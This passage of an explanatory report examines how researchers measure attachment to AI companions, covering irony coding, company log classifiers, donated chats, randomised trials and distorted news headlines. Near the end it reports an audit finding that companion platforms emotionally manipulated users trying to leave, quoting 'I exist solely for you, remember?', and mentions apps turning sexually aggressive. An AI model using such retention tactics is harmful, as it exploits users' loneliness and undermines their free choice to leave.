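A second interview matters because people's circumstances change. When Ofcom's researchers interviewed Amber again a year later, she had made new friends and said she was happier and more confident. If her "best friend" character had mainly filled in for absent friends, she should have needed him less, and a researcher could ask whether that was so.

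### Agreeing on what is a joke

After the interviews, researchers have to decide which statements were ironic. In double coding, two people classify the same excerpts independently and then compare their decisions. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two coders who call nearly everything sincere will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

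where *p*ₒ is the share of excerpts on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 200 excerpts as ironic and have ten in common. They agree on those ten and on the 170 that both call sincere, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Both would choose "ironic" by chance 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "sincere" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Although the coders agreed on 90% of all excerpts, they agreed on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them marked as ironic.

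None of the main studies reports how well coders agreed on irony. Namvarpour and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, but it measures how well a model identified posts by teenagers. Two of the researchers reviewed the themes together, so they had no independent judgements to compare. The *Large Language Lovers* team double-coded ten of its interviews but chose not to calculate agreement, because it wanted to bring out several interpretations. That is reasonable for exploring what a relationship means to someone, but readers can't tell how reliably the team recognised jokes. Zhu had three AI agents independently code a sample of posts to develop the themes. The agents had different instructions but ran on the same model, so they may have misread the same jokes.

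Even a high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right, since two adults can both take the same teenage joke literally. The categories may also be unsuitable. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of posts by parents and teenagers, codes role-play separately from romantic and sexual interactions, which include flirting. Two coders could agree that Amir's courtship of his captain belongs in the romantic and sexual category without knowing whether he would miss her. One of the study's role-play examples is a user who turned to Character.AI because "I have no friends to roleplay", which sounds lonely as well as playful.

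Coders could instead judge separately whether each excerpt describes a story and whether it expresses a feeling in the speaker's own life, with "can't tell" as an option for both. At least one coder should be close to the participants in age. If the coders still disagree about an interview, they can ask the participant.

### Why interviews cannot give prevalence

*Children's Media Use and Attitudes*, on Ofcom's website, describes the yearly interviews as a small-scale complement to Ofcom's surveys. Amber was the only one of the 21 children in her round whom researchers saw using an AI companion. Yet Revealing Reality, the agency that conducted the interviews, wrote about children in general when it introduced the results in *Children's Media Lives*, asking what happens "when children turn to AI companions for connection over their real friends". The researchers had chosen the children for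 variety, and even in a random sample of 21, one user would be compatible with a true share of users anywhere from 0.1% to 24%.

Four of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* traced their relationship to creative tasks. All 13 already had a relationship with an AI, so the interviews can't be used to estimate what share of role-players become attached. More interviews would not solve this problem if researchers kept recruiting in the same places.

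A small set of interviews can also miss a type of user. If one in ten users of AI companions is attached but jokes about it, interviews with 13 randomly chosen users will include no such person about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

Interviews can help correct a survey's percentage if researchers choose the interviewees at random from its respondents. Suppose 80 of 1,000 teenagers report an AI romance. Researchers interview 40 of the 80 and find that 30 have a real bond, which suggests 60 in all. They also interview 40 of the 920 who said "no" and find that one has a bond. Each of those 40 represents 23 teenagers, so the corrected total is 83. But one case in 40 is compatible with anything from about one hidden bond to about 120 among the 920. To narrow that range, the researchers would have to interview hundreds more teenagers, most of whom have no bond to report, and girls like Nadia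 would have to agree to take part.

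## Checking answers against chat logs, behaviour and experiments

An interviewer who asks Nadia to scroll up through her chat can compare what she says with what she typed. Companies hold huge numbers of these records, and some have published counts from them. Researchers have also collected chats from volunteers, studied what users wrote after a company changed their AI companion, and randomly assigned people to different chatbots. Joking distorts this kind of evidence less than it distorts questionnaires, because someone who has never had an AI girlfriend has no chats with one. Role-play is a harder problem, because Amir's messages to his starship captain may be just as tender as Felix's to his girlfriend.

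### What companies' logs show

In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. It classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological reason for the conversation, such as wanting relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so the last figure doesn't show how common such role-play is on Character.AI.

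Nobody read millions of conversations to produce these numbers. A classifier, here a small Claude model with written instructions, sorted them:

1. **Remove content creation.** The model sets aside conversations whose main purpose is to produce something, such as a cover letter or a non-interactive story. The *Love Island* episode that Suzy and her friends requested would go at this stage.
2. **Label the rest.** The model picks every label that fits from a list that includes coaching, interpersonal advice, romantic role-play and companionship.
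3. **Drop very short role-play.** Role-play counts only if the user sent at least four messages.
4. **Compare the labels with people's.** Three human raters labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. They agreed with the model about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) defines the labels. Companionship includes seeking friendship or emotional connection from the assistant "or a character played by the AI assistant". Romantic role-play includes pretending to date or to be in a relationship. Amir's and Felix's chats could each get either label or both. The line between romance and advice was also unclear. Anthropic suspected that one group of conversations labelled as romantic role-play was really about users' relationships with other people.

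OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of ChatGPT usage in a category called "expressing", which combines personal reflection, exploration and play. In narrower categories, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games or role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Neither of these narrower categories measures attachment to ChatGPT. The 0.4% may include people who treat ChatGPT as a girlfriend, as BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* points out, and the 1.9% presumably includes questions about how to get on with a mother-in-law.

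### Messages, conversations and people

United Nations University concludes from these percentages that most users treat ChatGPT "as a tool, not a friend". That may be true, but a share of messages can't show it. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a week, and 50 of them send two messages about how lonely they are. Only 0.1% of the messages are about loneliness, but 5% of the people have written one. In general,

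share of messages = share of people × (relevant messages per relevant person ÷ average messages per user).

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The share of users corresponds to 1,500 people per million weekly users. Mistaking the share of messages for a share of users would give 300.

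Counting conversations can also understate a relationship. Felix might keep one conversation with his AI girlfriend open for a year and start 20 new ones for homework, so the relationship would count as one conversation out of 21. Anthropic's sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, so a few heavy users did not produce the results. But because most people appear in the sample only once, it can't show who comes back every night.

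OpenAI's 0.15% also isn't directly comparable with the 8% of teenagers who told Robb and Mann that they used companions for romance or flirting. OpenAI was looking for signs of trouble, such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone like Felix might not count if he keeps up with his friends and his schoolwork.

Rare behaviour is also hard to count because even a good classifier makes mistakes, a problem that OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users are attached, and that a classifier detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 120 attached users and 499 others. The estimate is then 0.62%, about four times the true share of 0.15%, and fewer than one in five flagged users are attached. False alarms distort a log study in the same way that joke answers distort a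 survey.

### Can a classifier tell role-play from attachment?

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without any person reading the text. Five broad classifiers checked each conversation for themes such as loneliness or dependence. If one of them detected its theme, narrower classifiers checked for related cues, such as a user expressing affection or a chatbot using a pet name.

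Most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed any given cue rarely or never. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide the small group that matters for a study of attachment.

Phang and colleagues also compared cues with survey answers for about 400 users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection in their chats and sought more support. This is useful evidence against joking, because we wouldn't expect a joker's chats to match his answer. It doesn't rule out role-play, since someone acting out a friendship could produce both the answer and the affection.

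No classifier can reliably tell from a single line whether a message is role-play or sincere. If Amir's captain calls him "darling", a check for pet names will flag the word even though it is part of her character's dialogue. But a classifier that ignored fiction would miss the teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' study who described panic through a role-play scene.

A better classifier would read all of a user's conversations in order and label passages about the story separately from passages about the user's own life. It could check whether the user leaves the story to talk about a bad day, or comes back to the same character whenever something goes wrong. Researchers could test it as they would new scale items, on users whom interviewers had already sorted.

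### Stated motives beside donated chats

A company's logs rarely come with survey answers. Zhang and colleagues obtained both by surveying 1,131 adult users of Character.AI and asking them to donate their chats. In all, 237 people donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages. The evidence for companionship looked very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, from four options | 11.8% of participants |
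| Described their most-used chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% of participants |
| Donated at least one session that a classifier labelled as companionship | 92.9% of donors |

Companionship is probably more common than people's explicit answers suggest, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. But someone who uses Character.AI mainly for fun can truthfully say so and still call a character a friend, so the gap between 11.8% and 92.9% doesn't mean that four in five users were hiding something. Among participants who gave a main reason other than companionship, 46.8% described their chatbot in terms of companionship.

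The chat-based measure also has a very low threshold. Donors gave about 20 sessions each on average, and one session involving companionship was enough for a donor to be counted. If only one session in eight involved companionship, about 93% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one such session (1 − 0.875²⁰ ≈ 0.93). Classifier errors accumulate in the same way. Human annotators disagreed with about 7% of the classifications they checked. If every disagreement were a false alarm, 77% of people with 20 sessions and no companionship would still be counted.

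The content of the sessions suggests that companionship was much more common than one in eight. Emotional or social support was a theme in 80.3% of sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, which means at least 48% contained both. Play and support apparently occur together most of the time on Character.AI, so a researcher who sorts each session into one or the other will misdescribe about half of them.

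The paper also reports that 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main purpose had at least one companionship session. This figure is best ignored, because it is hard to reconcile with the 92.9% reported for all donors. Both could be right only if at least 86% of donors had named companionship as their main purpose, compared with 11.8% of the full sample.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk may be part of a story rather than a lasting relationship. They analysed the themes of each session separately, so they couldn't follow a bond from one week to the next. Donors received an extra $20 but had to install a browser extension. They chose which conversations to share, so someone like Nadia could have left out the chats that mattered most.

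The study's main result is that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. This held whether the researchers identified companionship use from the stated purpose, the description or the chats (coefficients of −0.48, −0.32 and −0.27). Jokes on the questionnaire can't easily explain a pattern that also appears in the chats. But the researchers measured everything at one time, so unhappy people may be more likely to turn to chatbots for company.

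### Grief when a companion changes

When a company removes or changes an AI companion, researchers can study how users react to a real loss instead of asking them to imagine one. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. De Freitas summarises research that compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. These are natural experiments, because researchers could not easily or ethically have made the changes themselves. Users didn't choose the date, so a sudden rise in sadness is probably related to the change.

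Posts became more negative after both updates. The reaction to Replika's update was stronger, with more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion's personality altogether. Comparing the two products helps separate grief from the annoyance that follows almost any update. Users of either product who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

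In a related survey, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. This difference may explain why Replika users were more upset by the change, though people who enjoy role-play might also exaggerate how close they feel.

Grief after a real loss is stronger evidence of attachment than a survey answer, because distress at separation is part of what attachment means. The people who posted also described their feelings without a researcher asking. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) points out that people may misremember their experiences in interviews and surveys, a problem these posters avoided by writing soon after the event. Someone who gives joke answers to a survey has no particular reason to become sad on the day of a software update, although news of the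 update may attract jokers to the forum.

Role-play could still explain the posts by Replika users, because the company had removed role-play. Posts that mourn a particular companion are therefore better evidence of sincere attachment than posts that demand a refund. The GPT-5 update didn't single out role-play, so grief over that update is harder to explain as role-play.

People who post about their grief are also a selected sample. Suppose an app with 100,000 users changes overnight. Two thousand users grieve, and 500 of them post about it. Another 20,000 are only irritated, and 500 of them post too. Half of the posts then express grief, although only 2% of users feel it. Nadia, who keeps her relationship secret, might grieve without posting. Different people may also post before and after an update. The posts therefore show that strong attachments exist, but not how common they are.

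### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

People may choose companion apps because they are already lonely or inclined to become attached. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned adults to warmer and colder versions of the same chatbot to test how its behaviour affects people.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the activations. Such replies include humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer and *v* for the vector, the altered model continues with

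*h* + λ*v*.

Setting λ to 1 gave the warmest version, 0 left the model unchanged, and −1 gave the coldest. The researchers preferred this to a written instruction because a participant can't easily override it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

Of the 2,028 UK adults who joined, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They were to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters or debate UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session.

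Each Friday, participants in the longer study rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100. Ratings were 6.0 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Sadness rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Yet over the same month they felt less and less understood, and the gap in how engaging they found the warm versions compared with the cold ones shrank from 11 points to 4.

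Random assignment gives this comparison good protection against jokers. Suppose a share *j* of each group answers as a joke, in the same way whichever chatbot they have. If the true difference among sincere people is *D*, the study will find

(1 − *j*)*D*.

If 3% of participants were joking, a true difference of 6.2 points between two groups would appear as 6.0. The same jokers could badly distort an estimate of how many people are attached, but they barely affect the difference between groups unless a warm chatbot makes people more likely to play along with it. The assigned topics (participants' own lives and government policy) left less room for stories than Character.AI does.

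### The goodbye test

Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't depend on ratings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay.

Forty-four per cent said goodbye. They rated their sadness at 65.6 on average, compared with 35.9 among those who left immediately. If people had clicked at random, it would be odd for their ratings to correspond so closely to a choice that meant giving something up.

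On the main comparison, however, ratings and behaviour did not match. The warm versions had made people sadder, but the difference in goodbyes between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.387). Moderately warm versions produced the most goodbyes, but the rate was also elevated at the coldest end. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the others, possibly because some had hoped for a kind reply.

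People may also say goodbye out of politeness. The group with only one session helps to show how much this matters, because a single session is unlikely to create a bond. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session. If 44% is the rate for the month-long group, about 28% said goodbye after one session. Politeness or curiosity could then account for more than half of the goodbyes after a month. The researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

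The month of conversations with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Warmth did shift people's ratings of the chatbot 14.5 points towards "friend" and away from "tool", and it raised belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points.

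Kirk and colleagues also classified 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. The warm versions led to about four more such people in every 100. But the classification depends only on whether each person's trends went up or down, so it includes people whose feelings hardly changed.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

In another trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gave adults ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes nine randomly assigned conditions, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

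Dependence on the chatbot was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers estimated time from usage records, so participants could not exaggerate it. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people who were becoming lonely may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could be responsible.

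Logs and self-reports clearly disagreed in the trial. Phang and colleagues report that people assigned to personal topics showed more emotional cues in their chats but described themselves as less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Anyone who had only the logs would have wrongly judged the personal-topics group to be more dependent. Those participants used emotional language because the researchers had given them tasks such as reflecting on their most treasured memory. Role-play can mislead a classifier in the same way, because users write emotional words to fit the plot whether or not they are attached.

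Random assignment matters when comparing voice and text. In ChatGPT's ordinary logs, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text conversations. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text users showed the most emotional cues. People who want to chat presumably choose voice when they can, which would make these cues more common in the voice logs.

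### Loneliness, and why staying is not attachment

Experiments by De Freitas and three colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred daily over a week of use but didn't build up. It seemed to come mainly from participants feeling heard.

This is more consistent with the steering-vector trial than it first appears. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions also left people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the month and their general health did not improve. People may therefore enjoy a chatbot's company in the short term without being any less lonely by the end of the month.

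In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison was not quite fair.

Relief from loneliness isn't evidence of attachment. Amir might feel less lonely after an hour of his starship role-play, as he might after a good film, but not miss the captain if she disappeared.

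The time people spend in an app partly reflects how hard the app makes it to leave, so a long conversation doesn't prove that a user is attached to the chatbot. De Freitas also describes an audit of five companion platforms, which found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics kept people talking for longer even in a sample of the general population, most of whom presumably had no bond with the chatbot.

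### Which findings survive joking and role-play

The findings below run from the most to the least secure against these two problems.

| Finding | Joking | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer chatbots make people sadder to stop (Kirk and colleagues) | Survives well, because chance spreads jokers across groups | Survives fairly well, because people discussed real topics |
| More people say goodbye after a month than after one session (Kirk and colleagues) | Survives fairly well, because a goodbye costs time | Survives fairly well, though some goodbyes are politeness |
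| Heavier use goes with more dependence (Fang and colleagues) | Survives fairly well, because records supplied the time | Uncertain where people chose their own topics |
| Some Replika users grieved over an update (De Freitas) | Survives fairly well, because the company chose the date | Survives partly, because the update removed role-play |
| Most donors had companionship chats (Zhang and colleagues) | Survives well, because donors had real chats | Survives badly, because play and support overlap |
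| Companionship is a small share of Claude conversations (Anthropic) | Survives partly, because people also joke with chatbots | Survives badly, because the label includes characters |

The best-supported findings don't cover the strongest bonds. The six-point difference in sadness ratings came from adults paid to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, which is very different from Maya's year with her girlfriend. The Replika posts describe relationships much closer to hers, but they come from people who chose both the app and the forum.

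### The missing teenagers

Almost none of this evidence is about minors. Claude's users must be 18 or over, and both trials and the donated-chat study included only adults. The average age in the ChatGPT trial was 40. OpenAI doesn't give separate attachment figures for teenagers, and researchers can't confirm a Reddit poster's age from a post. The large log studies also cover ChatGPT and Claude, not the apps where teenagers are most likely to have a character they return to. Results from adults can't show whether a 15-year-old would become attached faster than a 40-year-old or spend more of the time playing.

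Researchers are unlikely to get permission to give 14-year-olds a chatbot adjusted to make them attached to it, but they could study the effects of Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s. With the company's cooperation, they could compare 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it, using chats from before the change to separate role-players from people who talked about their own troubles. Follow-up interviews months later could show who still missed a character.

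False birthdates would complicate the comparison, because the teenagers most determined to keep a character are the most likely to have lied about their age and stayed. The lie would be informative, since it takes more effort than ticking a survey answer and is riskier than saying goodbye to the character. But a teenager like Amir might also lie about his age just to find out how his story ends.

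## Tracing news headlines back to the survey question

Few parents or legislators ever read a questionnaire. They read headlines, and journalists often shorten a survey question until it means something else.

### How "they or a friend" became "dating"

CDT reported in October 2025 that 19% of high-school students said they or a friend had used AI "to have a romantic relationship" in the past school year. NPR covered the finding on 8 October in a story that Michigan Public also ran, *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. The full headline continued "or knows someone who has", which still included other people but changed "a friend" to "someone". If a student has five friends and knows fifty people, then in the simple model used earlier for CDT's question, that change would lower the estimated share of students with an AI romance from 3.5% to 0.4%.

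The looser wording may have come from CDT. Elizabeth Laird, the report's first author, gave NPR "I know someone who considers AI to be a romantic partner" as an example of what students reported.

The meaning changed more seriously when writers left out the friend altogether. Landymore's headline, *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a “Romantic Relationship”*, did not mention the friend, though the opening lines kept "they or a friend". The text of Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now* (19 October 2025) kept "they or someone they know" for the one in five, but added that "another 42%" had used AI for companionship. That figure also includes friends, and "another" suggests two separate groups adding up to 61%, when CDT had asked the same students about both uses.

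Government Technology, a trade publication, also left the question's mention of a friend out of its text, reporting "nearly 1 in 5 saying they used it to form a romantic relationship". It also reported that 56% of students feel less connected to their teachers when using AI and that 52% would rather work with AI than with a teacher. Those percentages are for the third of students who reported the most uses of AI at school. Among all students, the figures were 50% and 38%.

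mitú's *One in Five Teens Admit to Dating An AI Chatbot* treated an answer that might have been about a friend as an admission about the teens themselves. mitú also reported that 46% of students knew of someone in a romantic relationship with AI, but CDT's table has only one figure for romance, 19%, which already includes friends. The headline of Marketing AI Institute's *A New Survey Shows 1 in 5 Teens Are in Relationships* used the present tense for an answer about the past school year, although the text still mentioned friends. On 31 March 2026, Minding the Campus' *The Loneliest Generation Turns to AI for Intimacy* opened with "One in five high schoolers has begun using AI for emotional and romantic engagement."

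Another CDT figure changed even more. The full headline of The Up and Up's *Nearly half of high schoolers have had a relationship with AI* also ended with "or know someone who has". In the text, though, "nearly half" is the 43% who said they or someone they knew had asked AI for relationship *advice*. CDT's question covered advice about relationships with friends, family and partners, so a girl who asked ChatGPT how to make up with her sister would count.

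The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) kept the original wording, "they or a friend", in its newsletter of 31 October, *CDT Releases Major New Research on the Use of AI in Schools* (2025). CDT noted that NPR, *Time* and *The Onion* had cited the figure, but didn't mention that other outlets had left out "or a friend".

### Do a third of teenagers prefer AI to people?

In Robb and Mann's survey, 31% of teenagers rated conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. Only 10% rated them more satisfying, and the other 21% about the same. (The base includes teenagers who had never used a companion.)

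The news agency dpa reported the survey on 3 August 2025, and The Star ran the story under the headline *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows*. The headline is wrong because that third includes teenagers who found the two equally satisfying, which isn't a preference for AI. The most common answer, from 47% of teenagers, was that conversations with AI were much less satisfying.

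The share who prefer AI to people is probably below 10%, since a boy can enjoy chatting with AI more than talking to his friends and still choose to spend Saturday with them. Only 6% of companion users, or about 4% of all teenagers, spent more time with AI companions than with friends.

The headline writer may also have had a different result in mind. Robb and Mann put the heading "One-third of users choose AI companions over humans for serious conversations" above a figure for users who had *ever* done this, and half of those users had done it only once or twice. "Choose" suggests a habit, and a headline writer could easily change it to "prefer".

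dpa's text has a similar problem. It opens with more than half of US teenagers "regularly" confiding in AI companions, but the survey asked how often they *interacted* with one. Arguing with a cartoon villain is an interaction, and only 12% ticked emotional or mental health support.

Other outlets went further. Fox News wrote that a third of American teenagers preferred chatting with AI companions "over having real friends", although no published question asked whether they would give up their friends. The headline of The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025), published a week before dpa's story, added "in place of real interaction". The third in that headline is a different figure, the 33% who ticked at least one social use. Roughly half of them, and possibly almost three-quarters, had ticked neither friendship nor romance.

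Some mistakes make teenagers sound less attached. Robb and Mann write in their discussion that "the majority" see companions as tools, but the figure is 46%. They also write that 80% of users spend "significantly more time" with real friends, but that 80% includes 12% who said "somewhat more". dpa repeated the phrase "significantly more time" and applied it to all teenagers, not just users.

Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) copied the opening of Gault's article on Gallup's survey the same day, including its errors. The copied text said that 33% of young people "had an AI companion", but they had said only that they used AI as one. It also gave the number of respondents as "more than 16,000", while the Russian newspaper *Vek* gives 15,925.

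A careful headline can be short. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) makes no claim about companions. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published three days earlier, is accurate but easier to misread. Its figure would include a nine-year-old who once asked ChatGPT about dinosaurs, and a hurried editor could cut "chatbot or", which would make the headline count that child as a companion user.

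### Surveys from people who sell AI romance

*The State of AI Romance in 2026* (Mercado, 2026) reported that 24.7% of US adults surveyed had used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend app. It was published on AI Girlfriend Coach, a website that reviews companion apps and carries affiliate links, which usually earn a site money when a reader subscribes. The site therefore has an interest in making such apps look normal, and it gains publicity by letting others reuse its charts with attribution. These incentives are a reason to examine the survey closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

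The respondents came from SurveyMonkey Audience, an online panel of people who sign up to take surveys. The title gives 2,150 adults, but Mercado analysed only the 1,709 who passed quality screening. The question was whether people had *ever* used such an app, and half of those who had used one had stopped. The headline "A quarter of Americans have an AI partner" would therefore be false even if every answer were true.

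The figure also looks high beside a Talker Research survey in which 15% of men and 8% of women said they had had a flirty conversation with an AI chatbot. It would be odd if twice as many people had used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend app as had ever flirted with a chatbot, though the surveys used different samples and questions.

One of Mercado's most surprising results is that 80.6% of current users said AI romance can be cheating, compared with 44.0% of people who had never used an app. Users who take the relationship seriously might well think so. But people who agree with whatever a survey asks would produce the same pattern, because they would claim to use an app and also agree that AI romance can be cheating.

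If sincere users held the same views on cheating as people who had never tried an app, 138 of the 211 current users would have to be automatic agreers to bring the figure up to 80.6%. Those 138 would make up 8% of the sample, the same as the share of opt-in respondents in Pew's comparison who said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions. Removing them from the sample would reduce the share of current users from 12.3% to 4.6%. This is only a possibility, since Mercado's screening may already have caught most such people, but it could be checked against the individual responses.

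Mercado also published results that won't help sell subscriptions, such as the finding that 64.6% of respondents said AI could never replace a human relationship in their life. The full questionnaire and tables are free to download, which many surveys don't offer.

Vantage Point's *Artificial Romance* reported that almost 30% of participants had had an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. Vantage Point is a counselling practice and can benefit from a striking number even though it doesn't sell chatbots. Institute for Family Studies' *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* (2025) repeated the claim, along with a figure of 54% for any sort of relationship, which included treating AI as a work colleague. According to The Independent, the survey covered 1,012 adults with a 3% margin of error, and Apple's Siri came fourth among the AI systems named. Siri is an unlikely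 romantic partner, so some respondents may have been joking or understood "relationship" very loosely, and the margin of error doesn't account for either possibility.

### Advocates have interests too

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) campaigns on technology in schools, and it used its press release on the survey to make recommendations about grants and research. In its newsletter, CDT wrote that AI in schools was "having important and widespread negative effects on students". That went beyond the data, because a one-time survey can't show causes. But CDT was more careful about the romance figure than most of the journalists who reported it.

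Common Sense Media had already recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions when it published Robb and Mann's survey. But an outside organisation, NORC, collected the data, and the report gives the question and base for each chart. It includes results that favour companions, such as the 39% of users who said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life. NORC removed 11 interviews because respondents had skipped at least half the questions, rushed or given the same answer throughout. These checks would catch careless respondents but few jokers. Still, readers can use the report to correct the "prefer AI" headlines.

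The Institute for Family Studies (2024), an advocacy group that promotes marriage and family life, wrote that many young people appeared to be turning to AI for companionship, but in its own survey with YouGov of 2,000 adults under 40, 1% said they had an AI friend. mitú later credited these results to MIT, in the same article that reported one in five teenagers were dating chatbots.

### Can coverage change the answers?

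A teenager who has read that one in five students is dating a chatbot may think "yes" is the expected answer and give it, which Peters calls a conformist affirmation. Jonah may tick the box because he found the story funny. Nadia may read the mocking comments under it and decide never to tell anyone.

Nobody appears to have tested whether news coverage has any of these effects on surveys about AI companions, so all three are conjecture. There is some evidence for parts of the process, such as coverage supplying jokes. In The Onion's *Survey*, an invented member of the public responds to CDT's figure by saying that many kids "just lie about getting to second base with a machine". That doesn't show that any student has copied the joke into a questionnaire.

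The evidence on stigma is a little more direct. Mocking videos made one participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* doubt their own relationship, but this is a single account, and the participant was still willing to talk to a researcher. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots hurt more than help people*, based on a June 2026 survey, found disapproval of using chatbots for support with loneliness or depression, but it can't show that the news caused this disapproval.

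Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen teenagers a headline before the questions. If the headline raised the share reporting an AI romance from 8% to 10%, they would need about 3,200 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. But the headline could also lead some teenagers to joke about having an AI romance and others to hide a real one, leaving the total unchanged. Researchers should therefore also ask about an invented app, since a rise in the number claiming to use it would reveal the extra joking.

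CDT may already have some useful data, because its survey was still running when coverage of Robb and Mann's results appeared in late July 2025. Comparing answers from before and after the coverage would be an easy first check, though students who reply early may differ from those who reply late.

### Technology panics and real harms

Exaggerated headlines about young people and technology have a long history. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes a pattern that has repeated with novels, radio and smartphones. The public becomes alarmed, politicians want answers, and researchers start almost from scratch with each new technology, so good evidence arrives late.

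People still disagree about whether social media belongs on that list. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) calls the alarm about social media a moral panic and argues that a Pew study undermines it. It responds to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks the evidence against social media is strong and points to recent verdicts against Meta in addiction cases.

Several writers made CDT's figure sound more alarming when they retold it, which fits the idea of a panic. But an exaggerated headline doesn't show that the worry behind it is baseless. Past panics are also a misleading guide, because people stop calling a warning a panic once it proves right. Few people now describe concern about using a phone while driving as a panic, for example.

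Some harms can be assessed without knowing how common AI relationships are. mitú's article garbles its percentages, but it also describes the deaths of Sewell Setzer and of Adam Raine, another teenager, who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it. Whether a company failed either boy depends on its product and the boy's conversations with it.

Researchers can find other dangers without a survey, by testing the products. In Syracuse University's *Communications, Law & Policy Researcher Examines Use of AI* (2026), the researcher Ortiz says that some companion apps became sexually aggressive almost as soon as a user showed romantic interest.

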